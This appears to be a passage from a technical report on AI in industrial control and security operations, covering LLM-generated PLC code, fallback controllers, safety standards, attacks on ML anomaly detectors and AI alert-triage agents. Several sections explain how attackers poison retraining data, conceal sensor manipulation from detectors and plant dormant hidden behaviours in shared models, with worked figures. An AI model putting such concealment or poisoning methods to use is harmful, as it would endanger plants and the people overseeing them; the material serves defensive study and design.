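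Both the controller and the software that monitors it can raise false alarms. If a monitor checks the tank once a second and wrongly reports trouble in one check out of 10,000, it raises almost nine false alarms a day. Operators will soon stop taking them seriously, and if each alarm also stops production, the plant will shut down and restart many extra times. Requiring three abnormal readings in a row would remove most of these alarms, but would delay the response to a real fault by 2 seconds, in which time the level in the tank would rise 4 cm.

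### Control code written by a language model

Language models can also write the program that a PLC runs. The risks differ from those of a learned controller because the program is ordinary code, which an engineer can read, test and correct before installation, and which then stays the same until someone changes it. Its errors are therefore easier to find in principle, if someone looks for the right kinds of error.

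Compiling the code is the easiest check. A compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the controller, rejects misspelled names and many mismatched data types. PLC brands use different dialects, so a program that compiles for one may fail on another. A program can also compile without doing what the plant needs.

Suppose an engineer asks for code that closes the steam valve at 95 °C and keeps it closed until an operator presses a reset button. A language model might produce these lines, which the PLC executes from top to bottom in every cycle:

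```
IF temperature >= 95 THEN tripped := TRUE; END_IF;
IF reset_button THEN tripped := FALSE; END_IF;
IF tripped THEN steam_valve := 0; END_IF;
```

The code compiles and passes the obvious test, in which the tester heats the tank to 96 °C, sees the valve close, lets the tank cool, presses reset and sees the valve work again. But if the reset button sticks, or someone holds it down while the tank is too hot, the second line cancels the shutdown in every cycle and the valve can stay open. Swapping the first two lines fixes the fault.

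Formal verification can find this kind of error. A program called a model checker examines every combination of inputs and stored values that its description of the system allows. The engineer gives it a requirement, such as "whenever the temperature is at least 95 °C, the valve is closed at the end of the cycle". Here, the checker would return a counterexample with the temperature at 96 °C and the reset button pressed. Testing every combination by hand quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added, since just 20 on/off inputs have more than a million combinations.

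The proof shows only that the code meets the written requirement. If the engineer writes "the valve is closed at 95 °C unless someone presses reset", the faulty code will pass the check. The risk is greater when the same language model writes the program, the tests and the formal requirement, because one misreading of the engineer's request can end up in all three. A person who knows the process should write the safety requirements separately. The proof also does not cover a stuck sensor or a valve that fails to move.

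Some faults take longer to appear than most tests last. If the generated code uses a 16-bit integer to count cycles of a tenth of a second, the counter reaches its maximum of 32,767 after about 55 minutes. On many controllers it then jumps to a negative number, and a timer that depends on it may never finish. A ten-minute test would miss this fault, but checking the range of each variable would catch it.

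The separation between writing code and running it may not last. CISA and its partners expect industrial devices to gain AI functions for designing and modifying control. If a device can install its own changes, the engineer loses the chance to review them first, and the code generator effectively controls the equipment. Owners should therefore make sure that a generator inside the plant can propose programs but not load them.

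### Safeguards before and during operation

Engineers should test the controller in simulation first, because failures there do no damage. They should include events that normal data leave out, such as a stuck sensor, a failed pump or a cold start. Testing only in the simulator used for training is unreliable, because a wrong assumption in that simulator helps the controller pass. Recorded plant data or a separately built simulator gives a fairer test.

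The next stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real PLC and network equipment run against a simulated plant. This reveals late messages, rounding errors and lost connections that a simulation on one computer can miss. CISA and its partners advise starting with simple, fast tests and moving to realistic ones, including hardware in the loop, before anything reaches production.

During shadow running, the controller receives live readings from the real plant, but its outputs go only to a log. Engineers can compare these outputs with what the existing controller or the operators did, and investigate every large disagreement. However, they cannot see how the plant would have responded to the learned controller's outputs. If the learned controller would have opened a valve at noon and the existing one kept it closed, the readings at five past noon show only the effects of keeping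 it closed. The six months of manual entry at ENEOS addressed this problem, because the accepted settings did affect the column. A person checked each one first.

Once the controller acts directly, an output filter checks each command before it reaches the valve. It can reject values outside a permitted range, limit how fast the valve moves and discard anything that is late or not a number. The filter should be a few lines of conventional code on the PLC, so that engineers can verify it completely. A fixed range is not enough, because keeping an inlet valve 60% open is harmless when the tank is half full but dangerous when it is nearly full. The filter therefore also needs to check the state of the plant, and something else must take over if that state becomes unsafe.

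### A fallback that takes over in time

A fallback controller is a simpler controller that takes charge when the learned one misbehaves. It has to do so while there is still room to correct the problem, so engineers must calculate the margin in advance:

margin = speed of the change × (time to detect it + time to stop it)

A tank whose level rises by 2 cm a second needs a margin of 2 × (5 + 10) = 30 cm if the monitor takes 5 seconds to detect the fault and the inlet valve takes 10 seconds to close. The fallback must therefore start at least 30 cm below the highest safe level. This is somewhat cautious, because the flow normally decreases as the valve closes. If it fell steadily to zero, the level would rise only 20 cm. But some valves let most of the flow through until they are nearly shut, and the full 30 cm covers that case.

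The calculation should use the highest speed the plant can produce, not the usual one. With a second pump running and the level rising by 3 cm a second, the same tank needs a margin of 45 cm, plus an allowance for sensor error.

The fallback also has to leave room for the independent safety system. Suppose the tank overflows at 300 cm and the safety system, which has its own faster valve, needs 5 seconds in total. If the level rises at 2 cm a second, the safety system must act by 290 cm. To stop the rise before that point, the fallback must take over at 260 cm, which leaves the top 40 cm of the tank unavailable to the learned controller. If the fallback's valve closed in 5 seconds instead of 10, the fallback could wait until 270 cm, and the controller would regain 10 cm.

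Switching controllers can itself cause problems. Switching to a fallback PID controller may make the valve jump if the controller's sum of past errors starts from an old value, so the PLC should keep that sum matched to the current valve position. The learned controller should also not regain control as soon as the level drops below 260 cm, because the two controllers may then alternate every few seconds. It is safer to wait until the level is well below the limit and an operator has agreed. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives guidance on detecting when to switch and on using a supervising function to keep an AI system within safe limits.

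Engineers chose AI to control the ENEOS column because conventional control did not fully handle the task. If the AI is switched off, operators must adjust the valves themselves again, which they can do only if they have kept the skill. A learned controller is likely to be most valuable where its fallback is weakest. But the fallback only has to keep the plant safe until someone solves the problem, so it can waste heat, reduce production or, if engineers have tested that stopping is safe, bring the process to a controlled stop. CISA and its partners advise owners to add ways of bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing safety procedures, and to specify in the vendor's contract when operators can disable the AI's functions.

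A person can also act as the supervisor, but this does not always reduce the risk enough. In an example from ISO/IEC, a driver takes over from a cautious automated car because they do not know the road is icy. A plant operator might likewise override a controller that is responding correctly to a reading the operator has overlooked.

### Why a safety system does not excuse a poor controller

The last safeguard is the independent safety instrumented system. Sakura described the principle at ENEOS as "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The quality of the controller still matters for safety, as the standard way of measuring safety systems shows.

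Engineers rate each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the ranges below. The middle column applies to functions that have to act less than once a year on average, and the right column applies to those that act at least that often or work continuously.

| SIL | Probability of failure each time it has to act | Dangerous failures per hour |
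|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Each occasion on which the safety system has to act is a demand. The expected rate of accidents is

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

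A SIL 2 function with a failure probability of 0.005 fails once in 200 demands. If a good controller lets the tank approach the danger point once in ten years, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year. If a worse controller causes one demand a year, the rate rises to 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 a year, ten times higher, even though the safety system is unchanged. To return to the original risk, the owner would need a safety function with a failure probability of 0.0005, which means moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 and meeting stricter requirements for its equipment, software and procedures.

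One demand a year also puts the function into the right column of the table, where its rating depends on dangerous failures per hour. The engineers who designed it for rare use would need to assess it again. A plant with a rising number of automatic shutdowns has become less safe, even if it has had no accidents. An owner who replaces a controller should therefore count demands on the safety system before and after the change, including those it handled correctly.

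The multiplication assumes that whatever causes the demand does not also disable the safety system. If the controller and the safety system share a level sensor that sticks at a low reading, the controller overfills the tank and the safety system does not trip. The safety system's probability of failure is then close to 1, whatever its rating. A second copy of the learned controller also gives little protection, because two identical models generally make the same mistake on the same input.

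The table also helps in judging ENEOS's four years without a failure. If failures occur at random at a rate of λ per year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Four years without a failure are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 0.75 failures a year, at 95% confidence. The highest rate that SIL 1 allows is about one dangerous failure in 11 years of continuous operation, and demonstrating that from experience alone would take about 34 years without a dangerous failure. ENEOS's record is good evidence that the controller can do its job, but it would not justify using the controller in place of a safety system.

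### What the safety standards allow

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety. Manufacturers apply it to safety equipment, while owners of process plants mostly use IEC 61511, which builds on it. These standards matter even where no law or contract requires them, because they represent accepted good practice.

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its software part does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices. Engineers had similar doubts about PLCs in the 1980s. Lundteigen recalls that many questioned their use for safety because software was harder to understand than relays, could hide faults for years and was easy to change. The first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998. But engineers could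 eventually specify and review PLC software line by line, which they cannot do with the parameters of a large neural network.

TR 5469 gives a more detailed answer, based on where the AI is used and how well engineers can verify it. It describes six levels of use, applied here to the heated tank.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions | Decides when to shut the steam valve |
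| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | Diagnoses a failing safety sensor |
| B1 | Helps develop a safety function that can decide automatically | Writes the shutdown code |
| B2 | Helps develop the safety system, with no automatic decisions | Drafts the system's test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | Controls the steam valve in normal operation |
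| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Forecasts steam costs from exported data |

ISO/IEC then sort AI technology into three classes. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review fully under existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose parameters they set by hand. For Class II, existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can cover what they miss. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III, even if the software libraries that run them are Class I.

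Existing standards can cover Class I at any level. Class II needs extra requirements at levels A1 to C, and ISO/IEC know of no adequate approach for Class III at those levels. At level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function, existing methods apply to every class. Continued learning during operation is possible only at level D.

A learned controller that moves the steam valve probably belongs at level C. ISO/IEC's example of that level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as in the calculation above. The owner cannot treat such a controller as irrelevant to safety just because a separate system backs it up. Under this scheme, the controller should finish learning before installation, and its supplier should be able to show that it meets the conditions for Class I or II.

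Deciding between Class II and Class III is difficult in practice. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) considers it an open question how engineers can verify machine-learning components in safety-critical systems. TR 5469 offers guidance and worked examples but sets no requirements that a supplier can certify against.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to do that. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as setting requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled systems, and for AI used as a development tool. Part 1 is meant to be used with existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

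A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. IEC (2026) closed voting on Part 1 on November 13, 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers Class I software, and Class II software if it also meets TS 22440. It excludes Class III software, although a safety integrity level can still apply to the hardware that runs it. On BSI's site, the draft scope of Part 3, which deals with software, lists Classes II and III after Class I without stating conditions for either, so the published text will have to clarify what applies.

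The new edition should also affect AI that writes PLC code for safety systems. The draft of Part 3 sets requirements for support tools, including those for design, translation and testing. A mandatory annex covers how much confidence developers may place in these tools when they run offline. A language model that writes shutdown logic would presumably count as such a tool, so the developer would have to justify relying on it as well as test the code it produced.

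## Attacks on the models that run or watch a plant

A learned controller can fail when its readings stop resembling its training data, and an attacker can cause this. Anomaly detectors, which raise an alarm when a plant's readings look abnormal, have the same weakness. An attacker who also misleads the detector may go unnoticed for weeks.

### Where an attacker can reach a model

The most direct way to attack these models is through live sensor data. A model's only information about the plant comes from sensor readings, so an attacker who replaces a sensor or alters its messages can change the output without touching the model. Researchers call this evasion when the aim is to hide an attack from a detector. The best-known case, Stuxnet, deceived human operators rather than a model. The malware, discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran while replaying normal readings to the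 control room, as Malikussaid and Sutiyo recount in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025).

Poisoning corrupts the data that a model learns from, and it does not always require access to the running plant. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to poison a model. Records of an attack can end up in an archive of normal operation because of a missing label or a careless merge, or an intruder can alter the readings stored in the historian. If a model retrains weekly on fresh data, an attacker gets a new opportunity each time.

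The third route is through the supplier or the cloud service that hosts the model. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) presents a reasoned threat model, without measurements, for automated greenhouses whose operators share models between sites. An attacker could plant a hidden behavior at one site that spreads to another with the model and stays inactive until a rare combination of conditions occurs. Each site also has far more influence on a model shared by a few greenhouses than a single phone has on a model trained across millions of phones.

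In a plant with several learned components, an attacker's best target may be a model that doesn't directly control the equipment they want to move. In *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) analyze a simplified self-driving car that an attacker wants to stop. While the car is keeping its lane, the best manipulation depends on how easily the attacker could fool the car's braking or parking models, even if those models are idle. The work is at an early stage and has no results from a real system, but it gives plant owners a reason to test their models together. If the controller of the heated tank uses a forecast of cold inflow, manipulating that forecast may be the easiest way to move the steam valve, even if nobody thought the forecast was critical.

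### How an anomaly detector adds up small errors

A typical detector is trained on data from normal operation to predict each reading from the others. For the tank, it might predict the temperature from the position of the steam valve and the flow of cold liquid. It then measures the gap between the prediction and the sensor's reading. If it checked each gap separately, it would have to allow any gap that noise could cause, and it would miss a small but lasting error.

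Many detectors therefore accumulate the gaps. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais (2019), in *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a common formula:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + gap − allowance)

S is the running total, which never falls below zero. The allowance is slightly larger than the average gap in normal operation, so noise alone does not build up. When S passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets S to zero.

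Suppose the allowance is 0.3 °C and the threshold is 2. From minute 4, an attacker makes the sensor read about 1 °C too low, and the PLC responds by opening the steam valve.

| Minute | Predicted (°C) | Reading (°C) | Gap | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 79.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 80.3 | 79.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
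| 6 | 80.6 | 79.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 79.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 (alarm) |

A detector that raised an alarm only when a single gap exceeded 1.5 degrees would not have gone off. Doubling the threshold from 2 to 4 would delay the alarm by about three minutes but reduce false alarms.

An attacker who keeps the gap at 0.3 degrees never raises the running total. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes this limitation, and Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, calculate how far an undetected attacker could push a plant. In the example, an error of up to 0.3 degrees could last indefinitely with the running total, compared with 1.5 degrees without it. An error of 0.3 degrees would probably do no harm, so the detector works as long as its predictions stay correct.

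### Why retraining is both necessary and dangerous

Predictions become less accurate as equipment ages. If scale on the steam coil adds 0.05 degrees to the gap each week, the gap averages 0.5 degrees after ten weeks. S then rises by 0.2 a minute and passes the threshold every 11 minutes, causing about 130 false alarms a day.

Retraining every week solves this, because the gap from scale never grows beyond 0.05 degrees, but it also lets an attacker hide a gradual change. Suppose an attacker lowers the sensor's reading by a further 0.2 degrees each week. The PLC adds steam until the reading is back at 80. The scale and the false reading together create a weekly gap of 0.25 degrees, which is still below the allowance, and each retraining makes the new state the normal one. After 50 weeks the screen shows 80 °C while the liquid is at 90 °C and spoiling. Scale and a falsified sensor both make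 the valve open further for the same reading, so a detector that receives only these signals cannot distinguish them.

Many experiments on this problem use data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant that a university in Singapore built for security research. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on SWaT data from 2015 and ran it on normal data from 2017, where it raised three or four false alarms an hour. Resetting its threshold with the 2017 data brought the false alarms back under control, but the detector then failed to pick out attacks recorded in 2019. A new model trained on the 2017 data had the same trouble, so retraining does not guarantee a useful detector even when no attacker interferes with the retraining.

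Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, compared five detectors on three datasets, keeping the detectors fixed and updating only the reference that defines a normal gap. On SWaT, four of the five flagged 78% to 80% of normal readings at a threshold meant to flag 1%. The researchers then compared three policies for updating the reference, using the probability that a detector rates a moment during an attack as more abnormal than a normal moment (0.5 is chance). On average, never updating scored 0.751, always updating scored 0.759, and updating only where the gaps had stayed high for most of the recording scored 0.809.

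Selective updating therefore seems the best of the three, but Shi and colleagues chose where to update after seeing each whole recording, which is impossible while a plant is running. The rule also transferred poorly to short batch processes, where updating helped in only 5 of the 17 recordings it selected.

Hourly updates made one detector absorb part of a ten-hour attack in the SWaT data into its reference, which lowered its score from 0.814 to 0.771. Pausing updates while alarms were frequent raised the score to 0.802, but the same precaution did not work for another detector. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends almost the reverse, suspending anomaly decisions after a change in operating conditions until the system has retrained. That spares operators many false alarms, but leaves the plant unmonitored just after a change that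 an attacker may have caused. Pausing updates instead keeps the alarms running, but produces more false ones if the change was genuine.

### What a little bad training data can do

Attackers do not always need months. Ozbek and colleagues trained 11 detectors on SWaT data after either adding attack records to the supposedly normal training set or adding noise to some of its normal records. The added or noisy records amounted to 1% to 10% of the training set. They tested the detectors on clean data using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attack readings caught with the share of alarms that are real. The table shows the results for five of the detectors.

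| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Attack readings missed with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reads sequences | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (compares a reading with its nearest neighbors) | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Angle-based detector (also uses neighbors) | 0.87 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Principal component analysis (fits a few broad patterns) | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
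| Isolation forest (separates readings by random splits) | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |

The neural network had the best score with clean data, 0.881, but this fell to 0.440 when attack records made up 1% of the data. In a week's archive, 1% is about 100 minutes of readings, although the study's attack records came from many different attacks. Noise in the normal records made little difference.

Detectors that rely on neighbors are easy to mislead because a few attack records in the training set give later attack readings a close "normal" neighbor. Detectors that learn broad patterns are more stable because those patterns barely change when 1% of the data does. The experiment may exaggerate the contrast, since the random split could place readings from the same attack, seconds apart, in both the training and the test data. But an attacker could gain the same advantage by planting records of the attack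 they planned to use. The stable detectors miss more attacks even when the training data is clean, so an owner who trusts that data might reasonably choose one of the others.

A high score on clean test data does not measure this risk, because no one in the test tries to corrupt the model or hide from it. The score can be misleading even for ordinary detection. More than 40% of the attack data in SWaT comes from a single attack, and Koistinen and colleagues found that one detector reached an F1 score of 0.72 while catching only 5 of 41 attacks. When they changed the alarm rule of their own model, its F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.03, but it caught 20 attacks instead of 15. Under the new rule, the alarm sounded once at the start of many attacks and then stayed quiet, which lowers F1 but which an operator might prefer.

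Slowly poisoning a detector that retrains is harder than the tank example suggests. The earliest study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), found that a detector trained on SWaT data resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. But later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) tested an attacker who controlled one sensor and had full knowledge of the detector. This attacker hid all seven attempted attacks when the detector processed only two readings at a time, and six of the seven when it processed sequences of 10 to 30. Many attacks needed long runs of false data, often more than the original training set contained. In that time, an operator might notice, or normal changes in the plant might undo the attacker's work.

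### How physics limits the attacker

Changing one reading is easy, but a plant's readings depend on each other through physical laws. Suppose 10 kg of liquid a minute flows through the tank, entering at 20 °C and leaving at 80 °C. Heating water takes about 4.2 kJ per kilogram per degree, and a kilogram of condensing steam gives up about 2,200 kJ. Ignoring heat losses,

steam needed = 10 × 4.2 × (80 − 20) / 2,200 = 1.15 kg a minute

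If the sensor reads 5 degrees too low, the liquid is really at 85 °C and needs 1.24 kg of steam a minute, 8% more than at 80 °C. Scale on the coil makes the valve open further, but heating the liquid to 80 °C still takes the same amount of steam. A steam meter can therefore distinguish ageing from manipulation where the valve position cannot. Even if the steam and inflow meters are each wrong by 2% in opposite directions, the check can reveal a temperature error above about 2.4 degrees. To stay hidden, the attacker also has to falsify the steam meter's readings, and perhaps the boiler's.

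*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, an early study by Erba, Taormina and colleagues first released in 2019, measured how much this constraint helps by replaying old normal readings during attacks on water distribution systems. On data from a simulated network, replay hid the attacks completely when the attacker controlled every reading. When the attacker controlled less than about 95% of them, replay set off more alarms than not trying to hide the attack, because the replayed readings no longer matched the real ones.

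But an attacker who accounts for these relationships needs to alter readings from far fewer sensors. On data from WADI, a water distribution testbed, Erba and colleagues altered 4 of 82 readings and cut the detector's recall, the share of attack readings it catches, from 0.68 to 0.12. They also ran five manipulations live on the testbed. The detector caught four of them when they were not concealed but none once they were, though in these live tests the attacker could alter every reading.

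Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, tested a SWaT detector that accumulates gaps much as in the formula above. It caught 24 of 34 attacks, but the researchers, who knew how the detector worked, could hide 23 of those by altering an average of 2.87 of its 12 sensors. Attacks were harder to hide when their physical effects reached more sensors. Those that disturbed six or more required altering 5.63 sensors on average, compared with 1.4 for the others.

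Inside knowledge helps an attacker just as much against newer detectors. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to wear out equipment and spoil the product without raising alarms, by gradually shifting the system's normal baseline. They tested it on a liquid-mixing process with a real industrial PLC. Against five neural-network detectors, the adversary cut recall by 17% to 28% with no inside knowledge, by 29% to 69% with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge. Mixing and dosing suit such an attack because their normal variation hides small disturbances, which would be more conspicuous in fast motion control. The researchers did not test detectors based on physical invariants, relationships that always hold in a working plant, so their figures do not apply to checks like the heat balance.

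### How much a few test plants can prove

Most of these results use data from SWaT. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) reports that SWaT has seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, while WADI has 14 normal days and two with attacks. Neither dataset covers a change of season or a major overhaul. Researchers have also tuned detectors on the same few attacks for years, so some of the progress may not carry over to other attacks.

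Such short recordings cannot show that a detector raises few enough false alarms for industrial use. Koistinen and colleagues cite a view that even one false alarm in six months can be excessive. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 18 months of normal operation with no false alarms. In the live test by Erba and colleagues, the detector raised two false alarms in seven hours.

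Chamanbaz and colleagues tested their detector on two simulated tanks that follow the same equations the detector uses. Real tanks leak and real meters drift, so detectors that rely on such equations will probably do worse in practice. On the other hand, many of the experiments give the attacker complete knowledge of the detector, which few real intruders would have. These results are therefore more useful for comparing defenses than for predicting how often an attack on a particular plant would succeed.

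### Defenses and their measured effects

| Defense | Measured effect | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Detector built on process relationships | Flagged 1.3% of normal readings, against 78% to 80% for four others (Shi and colleagues) | SWaT |
| Monitoring valves and pumps as well as sensors | Attacker had to alter 3.74 signals on average instead of 2.87 (Zizzo and colleagues) | SWaT |
| Judging 30 readings at a time instead of 2 | Poisoning took 5 to 39 false samples instead of 1 to 11, and one attack of seven failed (Kravchik and colleagues) | SWaT |
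| Two detectors with different sequence lengths | Poisoning took 62 false samples, against 8 and 5 for each detector alone (Kravchik and colleagues) | Artificial signals |

Longer sequences weakened ordinary detection only slightly, with F1 falling from 0.846 for single readings to 0.828 for sequences of 30. Kravchik and colleagues also found that a lower alarm threshold made poisoning harder. On SWaT, they could lower the threshold a good deal before false alarms appeared, but a plant with noisier sensors could not lower it as far.

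The detector with so few false alarms on SWaT derives its process relationships automatically from normal data. On WADI, it separated attacks from normal operation only weakly, scoring 0.675, so automatic derivation is not always enough. A heat or mass balance that an engineer writes by hand has the further advantage that poisoned training data cannot change it. This check should run separately from the model, preferably on different hardware, and cover the quantities that could cause harm.

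Redundant sensors help against an attack only if the attacker cannot reach them all. Kravchik and colleagues warn that duplicates protect against faults but not against a targeted attack, because they usually share a location, a supplier and the same protection. A second thermometer of a different make, wired to the safety system, protects better against an attack than three identical ones on the same network. Extra sensors can also be hard and expensive to add to an existing plant (*Grounds for Suspicion*, 2021), so it makes sense to start with meters it already has, such as the steam meter.

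A digital signature on retraining data shows whether anyone has changed a reading after the sensor sent it. It can't detect a reading that was false from the start, since a compromised sensor will sign false data too, as Malikussaid and Sutiyo note. Someone therefore has to review the data before each retraining and compare the new model with the original as well as with last week's. Suppose the tank's owner stops retraining and sends a technician with a reference thermometer whenever the predictions have shifted by a total of 1 degree. Scale buildup alone would trigger a visit every 20 weeks. With the attacker adding 0.2 degrees a week, the visit would come after 4 weeks, when the liquid is only 0.8 degrees too hot.

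CISA and its partners prefer a data link that only sends data out of the plant. If the hardware itself blocks incoming data, the link stops attackers from entering through the supplier's network, even if nobody detects them. However, false readings from the plant can still enter the supplier's training data and corrupt the next version of the model, which someone has to carry into the plant and install. The owner should test each new version on recordings of past faults and simulated attacks that the supplier has never seen, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one misses them.

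## Handing alert triage to AI

A large security operations center can receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and AI agents can triage each one in seconds. In a 2026 test, common agent designs closed at least 40% of the alerts that came from a real attack. A better design closed only 3%, but that result is less impressive than it looks because the test was relatively easy.

### What the agent does with one alert

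An agent given the password spray alert from the SOC example does much the same work as the analyst and the investigator did. It reads the alert, searches the logs for where the employee usually logs in and what the account did later, weighs what it finds, and either closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst.

Older automation runs the same checks on every alert, while an agent chooses its next search after seeing the last result. The agent can choose a bad search without anyone noticing. Suppose it searches the mail log for "jsmith", but the log lists the account as "j.smith@company.com". The search returns nothing, even though the log shows a mailbox rule that forwards invoices.

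An agent can also reach a verdict by restating the alert. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), a test from Amazon Web Services, calls this "alert parroting" and gives separate credit for evidence that an agent could find only by searching. The researchers' own agent found between 18% and 42% of this evidence, depending on the type of attack. It did worst on malicious files, because the cloud logs it searched do not record what happens inside a machine. Fixing that would require more logging rather than a better model.

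### Why the two errors differ

If the agent escalates a harmless alert, an analyst spends perhaps 15 minutes on it and closes it. If it closes a real one, the mistake may never come to light, and the attacker keeps their access. Closing an alert makes sense only if

probability that the alert is real < cost of a review / cost of a missed attack

Suppose reviewing an alert costs $10 and missing an attack costs $50,000. The agent should then close an alert only if the chance that it is a real attack is below 1 in 5,000. These figures are invented, but in most organizations a missed attack will cost far more than a review, so the agent should not close an alert just because it is probably harmless.

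A SOC can miss an alert and still detect the attack if the attack sets off other alerts. Someone scanning a website for weaknesses may set off a hundred, and the SOC needs to notice only one of them, but a careful intruder may set off only one in total.

### Why most escalations are false

Triage has the same problem with rare events as the generator warnings, on a larger scale. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 come from real attacks. A triage tool catches 97% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it escalates

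20 × 0.97 + 9,980 × 0.01 = 19.4 + 99.8 ≈ 119 alerts

Only 16% of these are real. The tool also closes 0.6 real alerts a day, or about 219 a year.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about the detectors that raise alarms. Because attacks are so rare, a detector's usefulness depends more on its false alarm rate than on its ability to catch attacks. The same holds for triage, as two changes to the example show.

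| Tool | Escalations a day | Share that are real | Real alerts closed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 97%, wrongly flags 1% | 119 | 16% | 219 |
| Catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 1% | 120 | 17% | 7 |
| Catches 97%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 29 | 66% | 219 |

A better catch rate means many fewer missed attacks, and fewer false flags mean a shorter queue for analysts, but neither improvement achieves both. A buyer therefore needs to know both numbers. Overall accuracy is not a substitute, because a tool that closed every alert in this example would be right 99.8% of the time while missing every attack.

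Rapid7 (2025), a security company, advertises a "99.93% benign alert closure rate" for its AI triage. If that means 99.93% of closed alerts are harmless, the tool could still close about 7 of the 20 real alerts each day. If it means the tool closes 99.93% of harmless alerts, the figure doesn't measure how many real ones it closes.

People make these errors too. Spending five minutes on each of the 10,000 daily alerts would take more than 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts, so few SOCs can review them all this way. Begimher and colleagues estimate from operational data that experienced analysts detect 85% to 90% of attacks, which would mean 730 to 1,095 missed alerts a year in the example. Their agent missed 14 of 475 attacks, or 3%. But it also escalated 85 of 319 harmless cases, or 27%, and at that rate the example SOC would face about 2,660 false escalations a day. The paper's figures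 for each type of attack imply a higher rate of 31%. However, the team designed the harmless cases to look suspicious, and an ordinary queue would contain many easier ones.

### Five common designs on the same alerts

Many security benchmarks don't test the decision a triage agent has to make, which is whether to close or escalate an alert. CyberSOCEval tests malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports, and ExCyTIn-Bench asks questions that an agent answers from security logs. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) introduced ALERT-BENCH, which is closer to triage. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. Each agent received one alert and chose its own searches before deciding whether to close or escalate it. The sample had 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

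The researchers compared five widely used designs, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Design | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own decision | 51% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the last result, up to five | 52% |
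| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 54% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 70% |

The simplest of the five designs did best, but it still missed 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and did worst. Yet 199 of the attack alerts were caught by at least one design, so enough evidence was available to catch most of them.

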